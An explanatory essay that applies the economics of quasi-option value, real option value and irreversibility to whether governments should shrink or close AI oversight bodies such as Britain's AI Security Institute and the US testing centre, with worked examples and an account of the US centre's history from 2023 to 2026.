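# Quasi-option value and irreversibility in deciding whether to wind down AI oversight

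## What would winding down AI oversight involve?

Several governments have small public bodies that test the most advanced AI systems and tell ministers what those systems can do. Winding down AI oversight means shrinking or closing these bodies and reducing or ending the agreements and legal duties that supply them with information. An official who believes AI progress has stalled might consider this because monitoring a technology that has stopped changing seems to bring little benefit for the money. The official could keep the whole system running, cut it to a core from which successors could restore the rest, or dismantle it, in which case a later government that wanted it would have to rebuild it.

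Since the 1970s, economists have studied decisions where one choice is hard to undo and better information may arrive later, such as whether to flood a valley behind a dam. Hardly anyone has applied their results to closing down AI oversight, so the application has to start from the general theory. The nearest published argument is *Radical Optionality* (2026), in which the legal scholars Winter and Bullock urge governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending freely on the ability to regulate later. They argue for this because AI may become "transformative", meaning that it changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They note briefly that if progress plateaus and it becomes clear that no such systems are on the horizon, their policies "would mostly be redundant". That is probably right, but the official has to decide before this is clear,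 while a plateau (a lasting levelling-off, as opposed to a temporary slowdown) is only likely.

### What the capacity consists of

Oversight capacity here means the people, tests, data, access agreements and legal powers that let a public body examine advanced AI and act on what it finds. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, has more than 100 technical staff and £66m a year. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its budget is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its allocation as $10m a year, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15m for 2026 because it includes half of a government loan.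 Budgets like these are the carrying cost of oversight, the amount a government pays to keep the capacity for one more period.

Winter and Bullock rank recruitment as the most important part of building capacity. They report that the EU and the US both struggle to fill AI posts, partly because private employers can pay orders of magnitude more than governments. The specialists use test suites, which are collections of tasks with a method of scoring how well a model does on them. AISI has run such tests on more than 30 leading models, covering help with cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Some of this material would remain available if the institute closed. AISI gives away much of its testing software, and in the US, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale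 AI has published DualChem, a chemistry-risk test made in partnership with CAISSI. But a test written for one generation of models becomes outdated, so someone would still have to write new ones.

Testers also need access to models, preferably before public release. AISI has early access through its collaborations with the leading companies. The American agreements are voluntary too, and Transformer adds that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on what the testers find. Reporting duties do compel companies to share information, and Winter and Bullock distinguish them from transparency duties. A transparency duty requires a company to publish something, as the frontier AI laws of California and New York do, while a reporting duty requires it to give an agency more detailed material in confidence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leans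 toward reporting, since companies must write detailed safety documents and in some cases send them to the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models.

Legal powers to act on findings are the scarcest part of AI oversight. Britain's AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and its influence comes from passing its results to regulators and to agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Closing it would therefore leave all existing powers in place but remove much of the information ministers rely on to decide when to use them.

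Restrictions, unlike capacity, limit what a developer may build. Examples are a ban on some kind of research, or a licence that a company must obtain before it releases a model, as in drug approval. A restriction can delay useful products or keep them from being made, and developers and their customers bear that loss. Winter and Bullock argue that capacity costs taxpayers money but barely affects innovation. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government abandoned after President Trump revoked the order behind it. They estimate that the whole burden would have been about five companies each sending one email every few months.

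The distinction between restrictions and capacity is not perfectly clean. Audits are more work for a company than emails, and a badly drafted reporting duty could become a real burden. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, also grants that he cannot promise that nobody will abuse new authorities. An agency with the means to intervene may find occasions to do so. Even so, the phrase "AI regulation" understates the choices open to the official, who can lift a restriction and keep the capacity. Someone who objects that rules slow the industry down has a reason to repeal rules, but much less reason to close a testing institute.

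### Weighing a cost now against a need that may not come

A household with two cars illustrates the economic concepts. Suppose one partner has started working from home and the second car sits idle. Keeping it for another year costs £900 in insurance, servicing and lost resale value. There is a 30 per cent chance that the employer will call everyone back to the office next year, in which case keeping the car would save the couple £4,000 in taxis, hire charges and the extra cost of buying another in a hurry.

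Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The car is worth £4,000 with a probability of 0.3 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is £1,200. But that benefit would come a year from now, and money later is worth less than money today, if only because money today can earn interest. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, £1,200 in a year's time is worth 1,200 ÷ 1.05, or about £1,143, now. Subtracting the £900 leaves about £243. If the couple treat the choice as now or never, this is the net present value (NPV) of keeping the car, which is expected benefits minus expected costs, with later amounts discounted. It is positive, so they keep the car. With a 20 per cent chance of recall, the NPV is about minus £138 and they sell. The decision changes at a probability of about 24 per cent, and nobody can forecast an employer's change of mind that precisely.

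What the couple originally paid for the car is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect their decision, because the money is gone whichever way they choose. In the same way, the millions that a government has already spent on building a testing institute are no reason to keep it open. But the cost of rebuilding the institute should count, even if it happens to be the same amount, because it lies in the future and depends on today's choice.

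An irreversible decision is one that is impossible or very costly to undo, so irreversibility comes in degrees. The couple could sell and buy a similar car next year, losing only the dealer's margin and a few weekends. If they must also give up a parking permit, and the council has a three-year waiting list for permits, the sale is much harder to reverse than car prices suggest. Oversight capacity also combines parts that are easy to restore with parts that are not. A ministry can archive test software for almost nothing, but it cannot preserve a disbanded team in the same way. The relevant measure is the rebuilding cost, which is everything it takes to restore the capacity after dismantling, including the harm done while it is missing.

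Suppose the employer has also promised to announce its policy in March. The couple can keep the car until then for a few hundred pounds and sell it if home working is there to stay. The NPV leaves this out because it assumes that they decide once, using only what they know today. Economists call the gain from keeping the car, and so being able to act on later news, quasi-option value. It depends on news coming. If the employer never announces anything and the couple learn nothing in the meantime, waiting ten years costs them £9,000 and gains them no information.

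Winter and Bullock use expected value to argue that governments should spend almost without limit on AI oversight. Even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money spent on it, they argue, a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would repay it many times over. For a government that shares their premises about the stakes, this is hard to fault as a reason to start, but it is little help in deciding when to stop. A large enough benefit outweighs any cost, however unlikely the benefit is, so the same reasoning would justify keeping every office open in the fortieth year of a plateau in AI progress. To decide when to stop, an official needs finite stakes and a probability that can fall as uneventful years pass.

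### Two kinds of mistake

A year in which new models barely beat the old ones could be a temporary slowdown or the start of a lasting plateau, and only later developments can show which. Even specialists with good data can misjudge this. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly predicting that it would level off or decline while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year. They use the example to show how badly institutions handle exponential trends, but it also shows that a respected body can predict a plateau repeatedly and be wrong every time. One case cannot show how often this happens, and some technologies do level off. Airliners, for example, cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s.

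The first kind of mistake is to close too early. AI progress resumes, and the government has nobody who can tell it what the new systems do. It then has to pay the full cost of rebuilding at once, when every AI company is bidding for the same specialists. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful, flexible powers take years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, and it matters because closing too early would be a minor error if a government could rebuild in three months.

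The second kind is to keep the capacity too long. Each year's cost is small, so the total is easy to underestimate. At AISI's £66m a year, thirty years of an institute that turned out to be unnecessary would cost just under £2bn, or about £1.2bn in present value at a 3.5 per cent discount rate. It would also tie up scarce specialists who could have done useful work elsewhere.

A government that closes its AI oversight institute too early will find out, perhaps through an accident, but one that keeps it too long never will, because progress might always resume the next year. An official who worries about blame will therefore lean towards keeping the institute, and one who has to cut this year's budget will lean towards closing it, but neither preference is evidence of which mistake is worse.

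### The position in December 2026

Winding down AI oversight is a hypothetical question for now, because AI progress was fast as of December 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The figure comes from an independent evaluator with inside access, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the estimate, but it does not suggest a stall. At the end of November, AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than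 the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A month earlier, his government had promised the institute an extra £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Burnham also told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Existing models are enough for such attacks, so testing would keep some of its value even if AI progress reached a lasting plateau. A calculation that counts a benefit from oversight only if fast progress resumes will therefore understate the case for keeping it.

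Governments have already weakened such bodies for budgetary and political reasons, without waiting for a plateau. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the American institute faced staff cuts in early 2025 as part of a general reduction of the federal workforce, and by mid-2026 Transformer judged that the administration had sidelined it. If a belief in a plateau took hold, it would give some officials who already wanted to close the office a respectable reason to do so.

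Whether that reason is a good one depends on whether closing the capacity is harder to undo than keeping it, and on what a government would learn by waiting.

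## What is quasi-option value, and how does it change the decision?

The theory of quasi-option value began with decisions about wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined projects with uncertain environmental costs. Studies of such projects usually replaced the uncertain costs with their average and treated the average as certain. Arrow and Fisher showed that in some important cases this makes a damaging project look better than it is. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had continued to do this.

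Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a clear version of the model. A government owns a tract of wild land and can develop it now, develop it in a later period, or leave it alone. Development cannot be reversed. The government knows what it would gain from development in the first period, but not what the land will be worth in the second, since a plant growing there might turn out to be useful. If it waits, it can decide after it learns the land's value. If it develops now, it learns the same thing but can no longer act on it. Fisher and Hanemann prove that, when the government must develop either the whole tract or none of it, expecting to learn should never make it more willing to develop in the first period.

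Fisher and Hanemann's worked example is a perennial wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if the tract survives. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the tract would bring any benefit, worth at most $6.82bn, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would, worth at most $7bn. The average second-period benefit is $3.111bn for development and $0.763bn for preservation. They still value the chance to find out before deciding at $0.328bn, so the government should develop at once only if development beats preservation by more than that amount in the first period. They call the example partly hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities, but it shows that learning can matter even when the odds favour development.

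The French economist Claude Henry published much the same idea in 1974 and called it the "irreversibility effect". According to Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Henry meant the fall in the expected net benefits of development once a planner allows for uncertainty and learning. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related the idea to the value of information, which in decision theory is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Quasi-option value (QOV) is the value of information conditional on not yet having taken the irreversible step.

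*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for QOV: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. All three apply to AI oversight. If an official knew that a plateau would last, there would be no reason to wait. If a government could rebuild its testing institute overnight at no cost, it could close the institute now, save the money, and reopen it when progress resumed. And if another year brought no evidence about where AI was heading, waiting would only cost money. QOV arises even if the official doesn't dislike risk and cares only about average outcomes.

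### The definitions

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the calculation for a yes-or-no decision over two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be the choices in the first and second periods, where 1 means the decision-maker has taken the irreversible step and 0 means they have not. If x₁ is 1, x₂ must also be 1. θ is whatever is unknown in the first period and becomes known before the second. The net benefits in the two periods are u₁ and u₂, and E is the expected value.

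Taking the step now has the same value whatever the decision-maker expects to learn, because there is no later choice to improve:

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

The value of waiting depends on what the decision-maker can do afterwards. Traeger distinguishes three cases, labeled n, p and l.

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

Here the choice is now or never. Someone who does not take the step today never takes it.

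Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

Here the decision-maker can postpone the step to the second period but will learn nothing new by then. The best they can do is pick whichever x₂ has the higher average.

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

Here the decision-maker learns θ before choosing x₂, so they can pick the better action for each outcome instead of the one that is better on average. The only difference from the previous line is the order of "max" and "E", because the average now comes after the choice.

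Three differences between these values give the decision rule:

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

The NPV here compares taking the step now with never taking it. The simple option value (SOV) is the gain from being able to take the step later, even if no new information arrives. QOV is the further gain from knowing θ when making that later decision. Neither SOV nor QOV can be negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore an extra option or extra information.

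Someone who expects to learn should take the step now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Adding and subtracting the values in between shows that

Vˡ(0) − V(1) = QOV + SOV − NPV

so taking the step now is right only if NPV exceeds QOV + SOV. A positive NPV is not enough.

One of Traeger's examples shows why it is a mistake to leave out the SOV. A project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its NPV is 1. Delaying it by one period multiplies both its cost and its payoff by a discount factor β, slightly less than 1. Without news, the delayed project is worth β, which is the SOV. News adds the QOV of ½β, because the decision-maker avoids spending 1 in the half of cases where the project pays nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5β, which is more than going ahead is worth whenever β is above two-thirds. An analyst who compared the NPV with the QOV alone, which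 is at most a half, would always go ahead.

### The calculation for AI oversight

For AI oversight, the irreversible step is dismantling the capacity. Suppose that keeping it costs 1 in each of two periods. There is a 0.2 chance that fast AI progress resumes in the second period, in which case the capacity brings a gross benefit of 8, and a 0.8 chance that the plateau is real and the capacity brings nothing. The official learns which is true before deciding whether to pay for the second period. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes no discounting, no rebuilding after closure, and conclusive news, though in practice governments can rebuild at some cost and evidence is murkier. Nobody has measured these figures, and only their proportions matter. If one unit were the £66m that the UK's AI Security Institute spends in a year, the benefit would be £528m.

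| Course of action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle now, V(1) | no cost, no benefit | 0 |
| Keep in both periods regardless, Vⁿ(0) | −1 − 1 + 0.2 × 8 | −0.4 |
| Keep now, choose again without news, Vᵖ(0) | −1 + the larger of (0.2 × 8 − 1) and 0 | −0.4 |
| Keep now, learn, then choose, Vˡ(0) | −1 + 0.2 × (8 − 1) + 0.8 × 0 | 0.4 |

Keeping the capacity permanently loses 0.4 on average and dismantling it loses nothing, so dismantling has an NPV of 0.4 relative to keeping it. Under a conventional appraisal, the official would therefore close the institute. But the official can also keep it for one period and then decide. If progress resumes, they pay 1 and gain 8. If the plateau holds, they close the institute and pay nothing more. This plan is worth 0.4, compared with 0 for dismantling now.

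In Traeger's terms, QOV is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. SOV is zero because, without news, the official would not close in the second period. By then the first payment is sunk, and paying another 1 brings an expected benefit of 1.6. The NPV of 0.4 is less than the 0.8 total of QOV and SOV, so the official should wait.

The 0.8 is the carrying cost of 1 that the official saves if the plateau proves real, multiplied by the 0.8 probability that it does. The official can save this cost because the news makes it possible to stop paying. The value of being ready when AI progress resumes is already included in the expected benefit of 1.6 from keeping the capacity in both periods. A briefing can therefore list preparedness as one benefit of keeping the institute and then add QOV, but if it describes QOV as the value of being prepared and adds it to the same 1.6, it counts preparedness twice.

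The source of QOV depends on what the official would do without news. Suppose that the chance of renewed progress is only 0.1. Keeping the capacity in the second period would then bring an expected benefit of 0.8 for a cost of 1, so an official without news would close. News now helps only if progress resumes, by preventing a closure that would lose a net benefit of 7. QOV is therefore 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. In general, it is the smaller of the expected carrying cost that the news would save and the expected net benefit that it would preserve. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) derives the same pattern from the prices of financial options, and finds that QOV is highest when it is least clear which way the decision should go.

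In the example, waiting is better than dismantling if the chance of renewed progress is above one in seven, or about 14 per cent. The conventional comparison, which considers only keeping the capacity in both periods or dismantling it now, favours keeping it only above 25 per cent. Allowing for learning therefore changes the first decision only when the probability is between 14 and 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, waiting is worth −0.3 even though QOV is positive, so a positive QOV is not by itself a sufficient reason to keep an institute open.

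### Why only the regrets matter

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the same rule while studying why business investment swings so sharply over the economic cycle. He argued that firms cannot undo most investments, so when they expect important news, they wait for it before investing. He showed that a firm should invest at once only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake in that case.

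For the official, the investment is dismantling oversight. Waiting one more period has a carrying cost of 1. Dismantling now has a 0.2 probability of being a mistake of size 7, so the expected regret is 1.4. Since 1 is less than 1.4, the official should wait, and the difference is again 0.4. This version needs only three numbers, and an official can argue about each in ordinary language: what another year costs, how likely it is that closing would prove wrong, and how bad that would be.

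This rule leaves out the savings the government would make if closing proved right. Bernanke (1983) called this the "bad news principle". Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains it by comparing a firm that invests now with one that waits for good news and then invests. Once the good news has come, both firms earn the same profits, so only what happens before then can make one plan better than the other. Maoz concludes that a government could cap the highest profits a project might earn, and so reduce its value, without changing when a firm should invest.

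In the example, "bad news" is the news that AI progress has resumed, because it counts against closing. Suppose that a real plateau would mean paying for the capacity over three further periods instead of one, with everything else as before. Closing would then save 3 if the plateau is real, and keeping the capacity regardless would be worth −1 + 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −2. The NPV of dismantling, which is the conventional case for closing, rises from 0.4 to 2. But waiting one period and then choosing is still worth 0.4, because an official who waits can also avoid the three later payments if the plateau is real. QOV has risen to 1.4 and SOV to 1, so their sum still exceeds the NPV by exactly 0.4.

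Closing an unnecessary institute next year instead of this year would cost Britain an extra £66m. A finance ministry might well point to the nearly £2bn cost of keeping it for thirty years, which is a good reason to close it eventually but a poor reason to close it this year. This reasoning depends on the official closing the institute when the evidence arrives. If each year's official puts off the decision, Britain will still pay nearly £2bn over thirty years.

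The rule is very sensitive to the size of the regret. Doubling the benefit from 8 to 16 would raise the gain from waiting from 0.4 to 2, while lowering it to 6 would reduce the gain to zero. Most disagreement about whether to keep AI oversight is probably about the size of this benefit, which depends on how dangerous the new systems would be if progress resumed and what the government would do with the capacity. In the US, where nobody has a legal duty to act on the testers' findings, a sceptic could reasonably put the benefit below 6 and use the same rule to conclude that the office should close now.

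Graham-Tomasi treats the expected regret as a tax. If a budget officer looks only at this year's accounts, in which closing saves 1, a charge of 1.4 for closing would lead the officer to the right decision without any thought about the future. He calls this charge a "quasi-option tax" to distinguish it from QOV, which measures how much better off a decision-maker is for having the news. The two can differ, and here they are 1.4 and 0.8. Hanemann likewise notes that Bernanke's measure is not the same as Arrow and Fisher's. An official who needs only a decision can use either the tax or the full comparison of NPV with QOV and SOV, but should not mix parts of the two.

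Bernanke also points out that uncertainty delays an investment only if that uncertainty is likely to shrink soon, so the size of the uncertainty is a bad guide to whether an official should wait.

### Real option value and the older option value

Economists who study business investment developed a similar concept separately. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought it to a wide audience in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which compares the opportunity to invest with a call option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price without any obligation to do so. Their real option value is the net gain from being able to postpone an irreversible step. Traeger writes it as

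DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}

The first term is the best expected payoff for someone who can act now or wait for news, and the second is the best for someone who must choose now or never. In the oversight example, the official who can wait expects 0.4, and the one who must choose at once dismantles the capacity and gets 0. The real option value is the difference, 0.4, which is half the QOV. The QOV is larger because it compares two officials who both keep the capacity in the first period, only one of whom will get news. Keeping the capacity without news loses 0.4 compared with dismantling it at once, and the QOV includes the gain from making up this loss.

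Fisher claimed in 1997 that the two measures were equivalent, which would have let environmental economists borrow from the much larger literature on investment. His proof takes the difference between two maximums and cancels the value of acting now because it appears in both. That works only if acting now is the worse choice in both maximums. In the oversight example, acting now is the better choice for the official who expects no news, so Fisher's formula gives 0.8 when the true difference is 0.4.

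*The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) points out flaws in the proof. It splits the real option value into QOV and a postponement value, which is what someone gains or loses by delaying when no news will come. In the example, the official loses 0.4 by such a delay, and subtracting this from the QOV of 0.8 gives a real option value of 0.4. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) replies that Fisher's claim holds for a decision-maker who would wait even without news, provided both measures start from the same value for doing nothing.

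Traeger's formula covers all these cases. If waiting is best and NPV is positive, the real option value is QOV + SOV − NPV. If NPV is zero or negative, so that even a now-or-never calculation advises against the step, it is simply QOV + SOV. If taking the step now is best, it is zero. The example passes through all three as the chance of renewed AI progress rises:

| Chance that fast progress resumes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
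|---|---|---|---|
| NPV of dismantling | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| SOV | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| QOV | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gain from waiting over dismantling now | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Real option value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Best first step | Dismantle | Keep | Keep |

At 0.3, the quasi-option value (QOV) and the real option value are equal, as Aslaksen and Synnestvedt's condition implies. They differ most at 0.1, where the QOV is 0.7 and the real option value is zero. The real option value is zero there because someone who should close immediately gains nothing from being able to wait.

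The same gap appears in Dixit and Pindyck's standard example, a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 now, and next year the price will move to either $100 or $300, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10 per cent interest rate, building now has an NPV of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the firm should wait, and the real option value is the difference of $173. The 2015 finance paper calculates the QOV as $227, which is the $773 minus the $545 the firm would get by committing today to build next year whatever the price.

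Economists disagree about which measure is more useful. The 2015 paper concludes that QOV has only limited use in applied work, since real option value answers the practical question directly. Traeger agrees that real option value gives the simpler decision rule, which is to wait if it is positive and follow the NPV if it is zero. But he thinks QOV and SOV together show better where the gain comes from. That is an advantage for AI oversight, because people who agree about the costs may still disagree about whether another year will teach them anything, and QOV is the part of the calculation that depends on this. But QOV is easy to misquote. An official who told ministers that keeping the institute open was "worth" its QOV of 0.8 would be claiming twice the true gain.

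Option value is also the name of an older, different concept, which Reiling and Anderson, in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace to the economist Burton Weisbrod in 1964. Someone who may want to visit a national park one day might pay now to guarantee that the park will be there. The older option value is the difference between this payment and the average benefit they expect from visiting. It comes from people's attitude to risk, and the OECD chapter notes that it can be positive or negative. Paying in advance is itself a gamble, because a person who never visits the park has paid for nothing. QOV comes from learning over time, and Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to the name to distinguish the two.

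A minister who says that AI oversight is like house insurance, worth buying even though it loses money on average, is appealing to a dislike of risk. That may be a good argument, but it is separate from the value of waiting to learn more, because it would apply equally to a government that expected to learn nothing more about AI. The 0.4 advantage of keeping the capacity for another period does not include any allowance for dislike of risk, so a government that feared a bad outcome more than it valued an equally large saving would have to add one.

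## How hard is it to rebuild oversight after dismantling it?

The two-period example assumes that a government can never rebuild its oversight capacity after dismantling it. Real governments can, but at a rebuilding cost, R, which includes both the money spent and the harm that occurs before oversight is restored. The example implies how large R must be for waiting to be worthwhile.

### Adding the rebuilding cost to the example

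The other figures stay the same: a carrying cost c of 1 per period, a probability p of 0.2 that fast progress resumes, and a gross benefit B of 8 if it does. Keeping the capacity for one period and then choosing is still worth 0.4. But dismantling now is no longer worth zero, because a government that turns out to need the capacity can pay R to get it back. It then also pays the running cost of 1 and gains 8, which leaves 7 − R. It will do this only if 7 − R is positive, so dismantling now is worth

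p × max(B − c − R, 0)

If R is 3, this comes to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is more than 0.4, so the official should close. If R is 6, it comes to 0.2, so the official should wait. Comparing the two plans in general gives a simple rule. Keeping the capacity for one more period is better when

c < p × min(R, B − c)

The right-hand side is the expected regret from Bernanke's rule, with a new upper limit. Closing by mistake costs at most R or B − c, whichever is smaller, because the government can either pay R to rebuild or go without oversight. In the example, the break-even R is 5, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. Once R reaches 7, rebuilding is no longer worthwhile, and the advantage of waiting is 0.4, as before.

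If one unit is again the £66m that Britain's AI Security Institute spends in a year, an R of 5 is £330m. Recruitment and equipment are unlikely to cost that much. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates the full cost of one technical specialist at the US testing centre at about $350,000 a year. Employing a hundred specialists for two years at double that rate would cost $140m, or a little over £100m. For R to reach 5, most of it would therefore have to be harm from the delay.

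Suppose that each period is a year and that the benefit of 8 builds up evenly over it, so each month without the capacity loses two-thirds of a unit. Suppose also that rebuilding costs one unit of extra money. If rebuilding takes three months, R is 3 and the official should close now. If it takes six months, R is 5 and the two choices are equally good. If it takes nine months, R is 7 and waiting has its full advantage.

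The harm from a gap in oversight may not build up evenly. If most of it comes in the first weeks after new systems appear, a short gap could do nearly as much damage as a long one. If it comes late, the government has time to catch up. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, thought the worst outcomes from AI and biological weapons were still some way off, leaving time to prepare. Cyberattacks probably allow less time, because an attacker needs no laboratory.

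### What money can restore and what takes time

Money can buy computers at once and hire some specialists within months. It does much less to speed up security clearances, legislation or trust.

Archived test suites would stay useful during a real plateau, and IFP expects a finished suite to run for many years before it needs a major update. But a government would reopen its institute because progress had resumed, and that progress would start to make the old tests inadequate. Replacing them is expensive. IFP's budget for a fully funded American centre sets aside $24.6m a year for developing tests and standards, more than for any other part of the work.

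Running a test also takes skill that archives don't preserve. A model's score depends heavily on the software around it, such as the tools it can use and how it can retry a step, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out its full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether it solved the problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty.

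People with this skill are hard to replace. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and adds that senior researchers will need more. Jobs at the American centre are open only to US citizens, according to *Careers at CAISSI*, a page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) notes that only 205 people received AI PhDs in 2022, though many good testers have no PhD. Governments can still hire quickly when they try. The Biden administration reported hiring 250 AI practitioners across the federal government by October 2024, about a year after its recruitment drive began, though probably few of them could have tested a leading model.

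Recruitment is likely to be harder after a closure than before it. Frazier argues that experts who might have joined the government will reconsider once jobs there look insecure, and Axios (2025) points out that there is plenty of private-sector demand for dismissed scientists' skills. Both are plausible guesses that nobody has measured. There is better evidence on how fast a government can lose experts. According to APS News (2026), the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12 per cent from 2024 to 2025, compared with 8 per cent in total from 1998 to 2024.

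Earning a company's trust takes longer than signing a testing agreement. Before handing over an unreleased model, a company needs to believe that the testers will keep the model secure and the company's trade secrets private, and a new office has no track record. The first American institute opened in late 2023 and announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so starting from nothing took about nine months. A second start might be quicker, since both sides would have the old contracts. Companies also have reason to cooperate after a scare, because a government's approval could reassure customers.

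Some of the work requires security clearances because it draws on classified information about weapons and foreign AI projects. A top-secret clearance commonly takes many months, however much the agency pays, and it lapses once someone has been out of government long enough. An institute that reopened after a few weeks could use its staff's existing clearances, but after several years it would have to get new ones.

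Legal powers can disappear much faster than they return. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but replacing one is slower. A Biden-era policy was meant to make companies screen buyers of genetic material that could be used in biological weapons. President Trump told officials to produce a revised version by August 2025, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a year after that deadline that it had still not appeared. Legislation also needs agreement on money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to establish the American testing centre in law, more than two years after it opened. But the committee postponed a decision on funding, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, admitted that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

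Agencies also have to learn to work with one another. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the White House planned to take direct control of three of the centre's senior officials, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre had been open for almost three years by then. If working relationships are still poor after that long, closing an institute may not destroy many good ones, and this part of R would be smaller than the usual warnings about lost experience suggest.

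### The American institute from 2023 to 2026

The closest thing to a real test of rebuilding is this American centre, which officials were preparing to cut heavily in 2025 and needed again in 2026.

Britain and the US each created an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped its work on bias and disinformation (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). By mid-2026, Transformer reported, it had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart.

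President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI soon after he returned to office, but this did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that this would gut the institute. Most of its staff were vulnerable because they were still on probation, usually the first year of employment, when federal agencies can easily dismiss people. Any young public body has this weakness, since almost everyone in it is new.

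On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about one in seven of the number it had planned. Axios reported that 42 of them worked on subsidies for semiconductor factories and that none were technical staff. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) gave the same totals. The plan to gut the institute is therefore poor evidence of what happened to it. The institute later lost people but kept a strong technical team, and in 2026 Transformer still described its talent as some of the best in Washington.

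In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in government. Its mandate shifted towards national security and foreign AI systems. In July a White House plan gave it a long list of duties, but its funding did not grow to match.

In spring 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos. It and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the government was largely unprepared. Within days the White House hastily assembled an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends power grids and other vital systems, still had no access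 to Mythos. The White House also removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started.

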